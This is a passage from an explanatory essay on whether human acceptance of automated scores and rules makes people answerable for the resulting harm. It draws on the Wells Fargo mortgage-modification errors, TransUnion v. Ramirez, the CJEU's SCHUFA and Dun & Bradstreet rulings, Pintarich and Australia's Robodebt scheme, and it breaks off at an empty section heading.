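# Human Acceptance of Automated Scores and Decisions: How Outputs Become Harm, and Who Answers for It

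## How a score or a rule reaches a person's life

Automated decision systems are computer programs that organisations use to make decisions about people, or to help an employee make them. Banks use them to grant or refuse credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, and employers to sort job applications. Some run without anyone looking at the individual case. In many others, an employee sees the program's output and then makes a decision, and the organisation will usually say that the decision was the employee's. Whether that is accurate matters to the person affected, because it bears on whether anyone could have caught a mistake and who has to answer for it.

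### Rules and scores

A coded rule is a set of conditions that someone fixed in advance and a programmer turned into software. For example, a benefits office might pay a supplement to everyone over 65 with savings below £10,000. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check that answer against the text of the rule. If a 70-year-old with £4,000 gets nothing, there is an error, and in principle someone can trace it, perhaps to a mistyped birth date or a programmer who misread the regulation.

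Analysts build a statistical score from records of past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. They fit a formula that relates borrowers' features to those outcomes, and the formula gives each new applicant a number, such as a 20% chance of default. No single case can show that this number is wrong, because four in five people with that score are expected to repay and one in five to default. An analyst can test the score only over many cases, by checking whether about 20 in every 100 such people default. An employee who sees one score on a screen therefore has much less to check it against than an employee who can compare a result with a written rule.

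In practice, scores and rules often overlap. A lender turns a risk score into a rule by refusing everyone who scores above a certain number, and a rule may use estimates as inputs.

### From data to execution

The information an organisation holds about a person goes through several distinct steps before it changes that person's life. The input data are what the system works from, such as income, payment history or date of birth. The output is what the system produces about the case, which may be a score, a flag, a category or a recommendation. The threshold is the cut-off at which a score leads to a recommended or automatic treatment. Someone has to choose the threshold, and this is a policy choice because no formula can determine how much risk a lender ought to bear.

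Acceptance means letting the output decide the case, whether or not one believes it is right. A clerk who has doubts and signs anyway has accepted it. An override means deciding the case differently from what the output recommends. Execution is the last step, when the letter goes out, the payment stops or the sheriff sells the house. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, using terms they present as their own working vocabulary.

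This chain has four parties. The vendor builds the system or supplies the score. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. The reviewer is the person who sees the output for a single case and can accept or override it. The affected person is the one the case is about. One company can be both vendor and deployer.

A system that flags people can flag someone it should have left alone (a false positive) or miss someone it should have flagged (a false negative). In an invented example, a welfare agency has 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. Its program flags 16 of the 20 frauds and 49 of the 980 honest claims. Although it wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, 49 of the 65 claims it flags, about three in four, are honest. The agency can raise the threshold to flag fewer claims, but it will then miss more frauds. The agency loses money when it misses a fraud,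 but a wrongful flag harms the claimant.

Writers on oversight describe a human as in, on or over the loop, though they don't all use these terms the same way. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system whose outputs take effect automatically, and can step in or stop it. A human over the loop sets the purposes, rules and thresholds and reviews results in bulk, but may never open an individual file. A coded rule is self-executing when its result takes effect without a human looking at the case. Organisations that promise a human decision generally mean a human in the loop.

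### Wells Fargo's modification tool

A well-documented failure at the bank Wells Fargo shows each step from a software output to harm in a person's life. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which required mortgage servicers (the companies that collect the monthly payments) to offer easier terms to struggling borrowers who met its criteria. A modification typically lowered the payment to 31% of the borrower's monthly income, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), which Gibbs Law Group filed for homeowners suing Wells Fargo. The bank was one of the largest servicers in the country and used software to work out who qualified.

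HAMP centred on a net present value test. The plaintiff's side in *Dore v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, another of the lawsuits, explains how it worked. The servicer adds up the payments it can expect if it modifies the loan and those it can expect if it doesn't. It discounts both sums, so that money due later counts for less. If the modified loan is worth more, the result is "NPV positive" and the servicer must offer a modification to a borrower who otherwise qualifies. The expected payments were estimates, but a plain rule set what the servicer had to do after a positive result.

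The tool went wrong in one of its inputs, the fees of the attorneys who handle a foreclosure. In its *Quarterly Report* (2018) for the third quarter, Wells Fargo told investors that calculation errors had overstated these fees. The bank never charged customers the inflated amounts. They caused harm only because the tool used them to test who qualified for a modification or repayment plan.

The inflated legal fees hurt borrowers, even though a higher foreclosure cost should make modification look better to the lender. The fees must therefore have counted against modification somewhere in the calculation, perhaps as a cost that the lender would carry into the modified loan. The bank's filing omits the formula, so exactly how the fees entered the calculation remains unsettled. The invented figures below assume that the tool subtracts the fees from the value of the modified loan, and they show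 how small an error can change the decision.

| Invented example | Correct fee | Overstated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Value of modified loan before fees | $152,000 | $152,000 |
| Attorneys' fees | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| Value of modified loan after fees | $150,800 | $148,800 |
| Value if the bank forecloses | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Difference | +$800 | −$1,200 |
| Result | Offer a modification | Refuse |

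A $2,000 mistake on a loan of this size turns an approval into a refusal. For a borrower whose modified loan was worth $160,000 before fees, the same mistake would have reduced the difference from $8,800 to $6,800, which is still positive, so the decision would have stayed the same. An error like this changes the decision only for people near the cutoff. An employee looking at one refused file could not have told it from any other refusal unless the screen also showed the fee and the employee knew what the attorney had really charged.

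#### How many people

Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018. It had wrongly refused a loan modification, or failed to offer one, to about 625 customers, and about 400 of them had lost their homes to foreclosure. In November it raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, after a wider review found related errors in the maximum fees the tool allowed. Those errors affected accounts in foreclosure at various times between March 2010 and April 2018.

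Those second figures are the most often repeated, but they were too low. Gibbs Law Group's class action covered people whose homes the bank had sold in foreclosure after the fee error. It began with 510 members, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Supplemental Class Settlement* (2021) dealt with 741 more people who fit the class definition but were missing from the list Wells Fargo supplied, bringing the total to 1,251. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, later put the improper denials in the thousands over at least seven years, though its count may include other faults in the bank's mortgage business.

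The number of foreclosures is also an imperfect measure of harm. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, by Ryder, Chambers and other borrowers (2021), describes two losses that it attributes to the error. The bank turned down Ethan Ryder of Ohio twice in 2012. In August 2013 he gave up his house in a short sale, selling it for less than he owed, so he is not counted among the foreclosures. The bank refused James Chambers of New Jersey in May 2013, approved him on a new application that September, and foreclosed after he fell behind on the modified payments too. An earlier approval might not have saved his house. The bank's figure of 545 counts foreclosures that followed a wrongful refusal, but nobody has established how many of them a modification would have prevented.

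#### Who saw the results, and when the bank knew

Bank employees at least relayed the tool's results to some borrowers. Debora Granja, a California homeowner represented by Gibbs Law Group, began asking for a modification in 2010 and reached a different representative with each call. By her account, they first told her that she would easily qualify, then repeatedly asked her to resend paperwork the bank had lost, and around 2012 told her that she did not qualify. The bank foreclosed, and in 2018 she received a letter saying that it should have approved her. Ryder got his refusals by letter, the second after the bank had reviewed his file for about four weeks. It is unclear how much of the calculation any of these employees could see. Some borrowers had no such contact because the bank never offered them a plan and so had no refusal to explain.

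The people who sued the bank disagree about when it learned of the error. Gibbs Law Group, writing in early 2019, put the discovery in October 2015. Ryder and the other borrowers, who could draw on later disclosures, allege that employees found the error in August 2013 and took it to senior management. The CFPB's findings support the earlier date. According to GlobeSt's *Wells Fargo Hit With $3.7B Fine From CFPB* (2022), which quotes the regulator's consent order, the bank became aware of the overstated fees in 2013, tried to correct them, and determined in March 2018 that it had not succeeded. NAFCU, a trade association of credit unions, cites the same order as saying that in 2013 the bank had concluded the error did not hurt borrowers' chances of a modification, which explains much of the delay. People at Wells Fargo noticed the fault in the formula, where it was visible, but misjudged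 its effect on the cases, and five years passed before the bank told the public.

#### Whose software it was

Gibbs Law Group alleges that Wells Fargo built its own tool although the government offered servicers a free one. The Real Deal's *Wells Fargo sued over software ‘error’* describes a later suit that blames the error on proprietary software from Black Knight, a vendor to the mortgage industry. If the later suit were right, Wells Fargo would only have deployed the software and could share the blame with Black Knight.

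The dates favour the first version for most of the period. Ryder and the other borrowers say that the bank replaced its old system with a Black Knight application on October 2, 2015, and National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo facing new lawsuit over old modification issue* also describes Black Knight's product as replacing an in-house one. According to its own November filing, Wells Fargo corrected the original error that same day, so the error seems to have been in the bank's own software and to have ended with it. The related errors in the maximum fees are harder to place because they lasted until April 2018, well after the old system was replaced. They may have been in the new software, or in a table of fee limits that the bank fed into both systems. The second seems likelier because the errors survived a change of program, but this is a guess. Either way, Wells Fargo was very probably both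 vendor and deployer until October 2015.

#### What it paid

The bank first set aside $8 million, which Gibbs Law Group calculated as $12,800 per customer, and sent cheques typically for about $15,000. By the first settlement, it had paid the 510 class members $15 million. The settlement added $18.5 million, with individual cheques for economic loss ranging from $14,000 to $119,934. The homeowners' expert estimated total losses at $65 million. The 741 late additions brought the settlement to $40.3 million, which the judge approved in January 2022, according to Law360's *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022).

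Accounts of the CFPB's December 2022 order cite much larger sums. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022) lists more than $2 billion in redress and a $1.7 billion penalty, but these also cover car loans and deposit accounts. The order lists at least $195 million in payments to borrowers for all the mortgage failures together. It is unclear how much of any of these sums relates to the attorneys' fees alone.

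### The argument from acceptance

When an organisation answers criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who made the final decision, it seldom spells out its reasoning. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, used part of this reasoning as a legal defence, arguing that it only supplies a score and that lenders make the decision. No single company or author necessarily holds all of the reasoning reconstructed below. Harm here means leaving a person worse off than correct treatment would have.

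1. An output alone changes nothing for the person it describes.
2. It does harm only when a human acts on it.
3. That human can recognise a bad output and refuse it.
4. So a human at that step prevents harm.
5. So whoever accepts the output is answerable for the harm.

If Wells Fargo had run its faulty tool on a batch of closed files as an exercise and then deleted the results, the tool would have made the same mistakes, but no borrower would have lost anything.

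Much the same reasoning supports the second step. Between a negative result and the loss of a home, somebody at the bank sent a letter, lawyers started a foreclosure, and an official or an agent sold the property. These people could have chosen not to do so. But some borrowers lost out because bank employees never offered them a plan, so "acts on it" has to include not doing something because of the output.

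On the third point, a reviewer, unlike a program, can read the whole file, telephone the borrower, and know things that the form has no field for. If Granja's account is right, several representatives looked at her circumstances and correctly thought that she would qualify, but their opinion did not prevail. People who can see a mistake may still not act on it, and psychologists call the habit of following an automated cue against the evidence automation bias. But people can see such mistakes in at least some cases, and that is the only claim made here.

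The fourth step claims much more. If a reviewer can refuse a bad output, then harm is preventable. But concluding that reviewers do prevent harm requires assuming that they usually refuse bad outputs and don't overturn too many good ones. People tend to assume this without noticing, probably because second checks are familiar from elsewhere. For example, a large payment needs two signatures, and a pharmacist reads a doctor's prescription before filling it.

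The fifth step rests on the ordinary idea that people answer for what they did when they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. If the third step is true, a reviewer who accepts a bad output meets both conditions. The fifth step therefore depends more on the third than on the fourth. Reviewers might fail to prevent harm nine times in ten and still be answerable each time, provided they could have caught the error. If they could not have caught it, say because the screen showed only "does not qualify", then their review is no safeguard and there is no ground for blaming them.

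"Whoever accepts" could mean either Wells Fargo or the representative who passed the result on to Granja. The bank described the decision as its own in its letters to borrowers ("We based our decision on a faulty calculation and we're sorry"), and it paid. But an assurance that a human makes the final decision directs attention to an individual employee, who in this case had not written the formula and may never have seen the fee.

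## When a score already counts as the decision

The argument from acceptance begins with the claim that an output alone changes nothing for the person it describes. That is plausible for a test run on closed files, but less so for a credit score that a bank follows almost every time. Suppose a credit bureau calculates that a woman has a 12% chance of defaulting and sends that figure to a bank. The bank refuses anyone above 10%, an employee confirms the refusal, and the bank sends her a letter. The bureau would say that its figure was only a preparatory step, that the employee's confirmation was the decision, and that the letter carried it out. But anyone who knew her score and the bank's threshold could have told her the result before the employee opened her file.

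Judges have drawn the line at different points in sequences like this one. The US Supreme Court drew it where a credit file reaches an outsider, the EU's highest court where the score is calculated, and an Australian court where a tax officer makes up their mind. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were answering different legal questions: who can sue for damages, what data protection law covers, and whether an official has already used a power. None of the courts set out to decide whether an output can harm someone in the ordinary sense of the word, so each ruling is only indirect evidence about the claim.

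### A false alert in a credit file

The best legal support for the claim is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. TransUnion, a US credit bureau, put alerts on some people's files saying they might be on a Treasury Department list of national security threats. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, the bureau matched people by name alone, so someone could be flagged for sharing a name with a sanctioned drug trafficker. Ramirez lost a car loan because of one such alert, as the law firm Goodwin (2021) recounts.

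Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had the alert in their files. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a US legal association, TransUnion had sent third parties reports containing the alert for 1,853 of them, and the other 6,332 conceded that it had sent nothing about them to potential creditors during the period the lawsuit covered. The federal appeals court had still upheld damages for all 8,185, reasoning that an alert in the file exposed each of them to a material risk of harm.

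The Supreme Court disagreed. To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury similar to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. The Court held that the 1,853 had such an injury and the 6,332 did not, because a mere risk of future harm was not enough. More than three-quarters of the class therefore lost their claim to damages. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' analyses, the 6,332 lacked standing even if their reports had circulated inside TransUnion or gone to one of its vendors.

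This fits the claim about outputs, because all 8,185 files contained the same kind of false alert and the two groups differed in what TransUnion later did with it. Defamation law is similar, since a person generally can't sue over a false statement about them until it reaches a third person.

However, the ruling only partly supports the wider argument. The 1,853 people had standing because TransUnion had passed their reports to someone else. They did not each have to show that a lender had read the alert, believed it, or turned them down because of it. So the Court found an injury before anyone accepted the output. If that is right, the argument's second step, that an output does harm only when a human acts on it, is wrong about anyone in this group whose report a lender received and ignored.

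Four of the nine justices would have let more people sue. Clarence Thomas, joined by Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, wrote that TransUnion's conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", and that even people whose reports it never sent out had suffered harm. He would let people sue whenever someone violates an individual right that Congress gave them. Kagan did not accept that rule and wrote separately. According to *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* (Howe, 2021), she still thought the Constitution required a concrete injury, but expected her approach to reach the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case.

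The justices disagree partly about whether being exposed to a loss is itself a loss. Many of the 6,332 would probably have ended up in Ramirez's position if they had applied for a loan. The alert had not yet cost them anything, but it had made their prospects worse, and they may not have known it was there. Anyone who considers worse prospects a harm will side with the dissenters, at least about the facts. If only realised losses count, an alert that is never sent harms nobody, but that view must still address the fact that the alert is sent automatically whenever the person applies for a loan.

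### SCHUFA's defence

In Europe the question came up in a dispute between the German credit bureau SCHUFA and a woman the courts call OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and outlined its method, but would not say which of her characteristics it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued, as mentioned earlier, that its customers make the decisions.

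OQ complained in 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could already be a decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

#### What Article 22 covers

The question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to face "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability.

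An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her own view, and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

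#### How the court reached its answer

The CJEU split the first paragraph into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

The first condition is that there must be a "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The CJEU noted that the regulation's preamble uses the word broadly, to include "a measure" that affects someone, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that the word could also cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was met because everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and that a program produced the number. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score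 is too low. The score therefore had a "determining role", and calculating it was itself an automated decision.

The bank's employees have a surprisingly small part in this reasoning. To decide whether the process was solely automated, the court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, and did not ask whether anyone at the bank had looked at OQ's application. What the bank's staff did mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected people. A bank could have an employee read and sign every refusal, and the score would still be an automated decision if the employee almost always followed it. SCHUFA's argument that somebody else decides was therefore no defence on these facts, even if it was literally true. (What a reviewer would have to do for the review to count as real is a separate question.)

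The first condition is the most contestable. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that nobody disputed that Article 22 covers granting or refusing credit, but that it is less clear whether a score is a decision. In ordinary English it usually isn't. A doctor who reports a blood pressure of 180 has measured something, and the patient or another doctor decides what to do about it. The CJEU's answer is justified only because of how banks used the score. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about that use, as it normally does with facts, so a case with different evidence about lenders could end differently.

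#### The gap in protection

The CJEU also argued from what would happen if, as SCHUFA claimed, only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ could not demand this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She might be able to demand it from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores. The other limits in Article 22 would not apply to the score either, although it had in practice settled her application.

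This argument is stronger on what the law should achieve than on what a decision is. A critic could reply that lawmakers might have closed the gap more directly by making every credit bureau explain its scores, whether or not a score counts as a decision. But the court had to interpret the GDPR as written, and the right to an explanation of the logic depended on an automated decision. Stretching the word "decision", as the court did, seems better than leaving OQ with nobody to ask for that explanation.

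### How much reliance is enough

The final ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU did not define "strongly" as a percentage. On one reading, in the National Law Review, a refusal need not follow automatically from the score, as long as the score rules the person out in practice. That helps with easy cases, such as a bank with a fixed cut-off, but less with cases where employees weigh the score along with other factors.

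The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often low scores and refusals go together, not how much the lender relies on the score. In the following invented example of the difference, each lender has 100 applicants with low scores, and we assume for simplicity that a low score never makes a lender more willing to lend.

| Invented lender | Refusals when staff see the score | Refusals if staff never saw it | Refusals the score caused |
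|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 97 | 30 | 67 |
| East Bank | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| South Bank | 40 | 30 | 10 |

North Bank and East Bank both refuse almost everyone with a low score. But East Bank would have refused most of the same people without the score, perhaps because their incomes were too low for the loans they wanted. The score has a determining role at North Bank and probably not at South Bank. East Bank is harder to classify because the score has a determining role there if the test is how often refusal follows a low score, but not if the test is whether the score changed the decisions.

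The Wiesbaden court had also observed that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone, which sounds more like a claim about causes. If that is the right test, the figures that matter are those in the last column, which are difficult to get. A lender could estimate them by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of applications and comparing the results, but it may be reluctant to do so if the test would probably show that Article 22 applies.

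#### One score, two lenders

On the wording of the ruling, the same score, calculated with the same formula, can be a decision when a bureau sends it to North Bank and only information when it sends it to South Bank, because the classification depends on how each bank uses it. The bureau may know little about that use, and the applicant even less. An applicant who asks SCHUFA to explain her score could find that her right to an answer depends on the habits of a bank's lending department. The bureau also has to calculate the score before the bank can rely on it, so it may be unclear at that point whether the calculation is a decision.

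A court could avoid much of this by asking how lenders generally use a type of score, instead of looking at each lender separately. The Wiesbaden finding was about banks in general, and the CJEU accepted it without examining the lender that had refused OQ. But South Bank's applicants would then count as subject to an automated decision even though its staff really weigh each case. The lender-by-lender reading fits the ruling's wording better, but the general one would be much easier to apply. The CJEU did not have to choose, because both readings gave the same result on the facts before it.

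### What the person must be able to find out

An Austrian case shows what follows for the affected person once a score counts as a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

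D&B lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her no new information. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities decided that D&B had done enough. She then went to the administrative court in Vienna. The judges there noticed that the information D&B had given her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. They thought there were clear signs that what D&B had told her was untrue.

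An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that D&B disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that D&B list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

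The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her give her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

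The words "actually applied" matter in a case like CK's because a clear account of how D&B usually scores people would not have helped her if D&B had scored her differently. The case also supports the CJEU's concern about a gap. The phone company refused the contract, but D&B held the formula and the values for each factor, and CK spent years in dispute with D&B to get them.

### What followed for SCHUFA and Article 22

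The CJEU interpreted the GDPR and sent the dispute back to Wiesbaden without ordering SCHUFA to stop scoring. The remaining question was whether German law authorised the practice under the second exception in Article 22. The obvious candidate was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, because the paragraph regulates how companies use a score, not how a bureau calculates one. If the paragraph was not a valid basis, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition. By then SCHUFA had erased the score that OQ was disputing, so the case mattered more for SCHUFA's scoring in general than for that score. The law firm Michalsons described the case as ongoing after its return to Wiesbaden.

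The EU is also rewriting parts of the GDPR. The European Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position at that point, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes, and Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a final text in talks with the Commission. In mid-November 2026, a headline on the German news site netzpolitik.org, under the topic *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Until a new text takes effect, Article 22 keeps the wording that the CJEU interpreted.

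### A letter that nobody decided to send

European judges treated a calculation as a decision without asking whether anyone had thought about the case. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no one had thought about the case. Unusually, the letter favoured the person who received it.

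Joseph Pintarich had filed several years' tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then typed details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including the interest. Celantano sent it without reading it. He later testified that he had not expected the sentence about interest and could not explain how it got there. He had never decided to cancel the interest, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

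Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money, and paid on time. The tax office then said it was still considering the interest, and eventually cancelled only a small part of it. The letter would have saved him about A$318,000 if it had been a decision. He argued that it was, and that the office had therefore used its power and could not use it again.

He lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached the conclusion. They accepted that this might look unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought such cases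 would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. He thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without reading it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and he saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The expectation that a human mind reaches a decision before it is issued, he wrote, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority's view stands because the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal in October 2018, seeing too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018,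 *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

Pintarich took out a loan and paid more than A$800,000 within eight weeks because of the letter, even though under the majority's test it had no legal force without a human conclusion behind it. Kerr pointed out that the bank may have lost out too, if it lent money it would otherwise have kept. So the majority's test doesn't show that an output alone changes nothing. The argument from acceptance covers only the reviewer and leaves out the people an output describes, who can act on it themselves.

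The test is also awkward for organisations that rely on a human signature. Celantano let the letter determine what the tax office told Pintarich, and the majority did not regard that as deciding. By the same reasoning, a clerk who confirms a hundred refusals without thinking about any of them has not decided those cases. The majority did not go that far. They said a decision generally involves their two requirements, but accepted that in other settings a court might find a decision without any mental engagement. A court had done so in an earlier case, where a council received two applications to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day and, by granting one, also refused the other.

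Lawmakers can remove the need for a human conclusion. Kerr gave the example of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program can make decisions that count as the agency's own.

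## Harm when nobody reviews the single case

When a law lets a computer program decide on an agency's behalf, the program's output may take effect without any clerk acting on it. The second step of the argument from acceptance is that an output does harm only when a human acts on it. For such a system, that claim is either false or refers to some human act other than a clerk's.

### From the counter to the software

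In some offices, clerks stopped deciding individual cases decades ago. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch government's handling of student grants and traffic fines.

The officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

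The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and the computer gradually took over the assessment too. In the early 1980s an official was still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, employees mostly typed in the students' forms. The computer made and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

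Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, using the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal directly with the public and can use their own judgment. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through software that has already determined much of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless someone complains, and the important employees are the system designers.

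Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could later consider the circumstances. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central computer issued a fixed fine.

On this account, discretion moved to the designers and legal staff who turned the law into code, because they had to decide what its vague terms meant. The student grants software, for example, applied its designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses to everyone, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. An official who misread those rules would have made the mistake only in his own files.

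This was partly an improvement. The software could not detect who had come by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research suggesting that decisions followed the law more closely when an expert system fully supported them. But the system was also more rigid. A driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, and the new law removed that chance.

Suppose a camera misreads a number plate, and the owner of the wrong car gets a fine and pays without objecting. She has lost money although no official reviewed her case. People designed the system that fined her, but they did so before the photograph existed, so they can't have been acting on the misreading.

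### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme worked in a similar way, but on a much larger scale and with an unlawful rule. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated process to look for welfare overpayments and recover the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which was neither accurate nor lawful as the scheme used it.

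A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office held income totals for longer periods. The program spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

In this invented example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (all amounts for Robodebt are in Australian dollars). A casual shop worker earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. She then gets no shifts for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income, and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

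| Invented example: the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

The calculation would have been right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have irregular work. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy thought this should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers in charge. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, had warned about the method in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

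#### Who had to prove what

When the two figures differed, the system sent the recipient a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income by a set date. If she did not reply, or her documents did not explain the difference, it used the averaged income instead of the income she had reported. It then calculated the overpayment and sent a second letter with the amount she owed. If she did not pay, the government could take the money from her tax refund or bank account, and it also used private debt collectors.

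So the first person to check a debt was often the person who supposedly owed it. She was left with much of a reviewer's work but had no power to overrule the result. The debt stood unless she disproved the calculation, which sometimes required payslips from several years earlier.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the automation at the scheme's outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". But an extra employee would have helped the shop worker only if they had asked when she earned the money. An employee who checked only that the program had divided $26,000 by 26 correctly would have approved her debt.

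#### How much the government took

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. That averages roughly $4,100 per person pursued and $2,000 per person who paid. The government argued in court that some of these people had been overpaid, though it had no lawful basis for the amounts it demanded. If it was right, fewer than 433,000 people owed nothing.

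Recipients could challenge a false debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. The tribunal could correct the debts it reviewed, but not the rule that was producing the others. The government did not change the scheme to comply, and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. In November 2019, in a test case called *Amato*, it conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

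### What ministers and officials did

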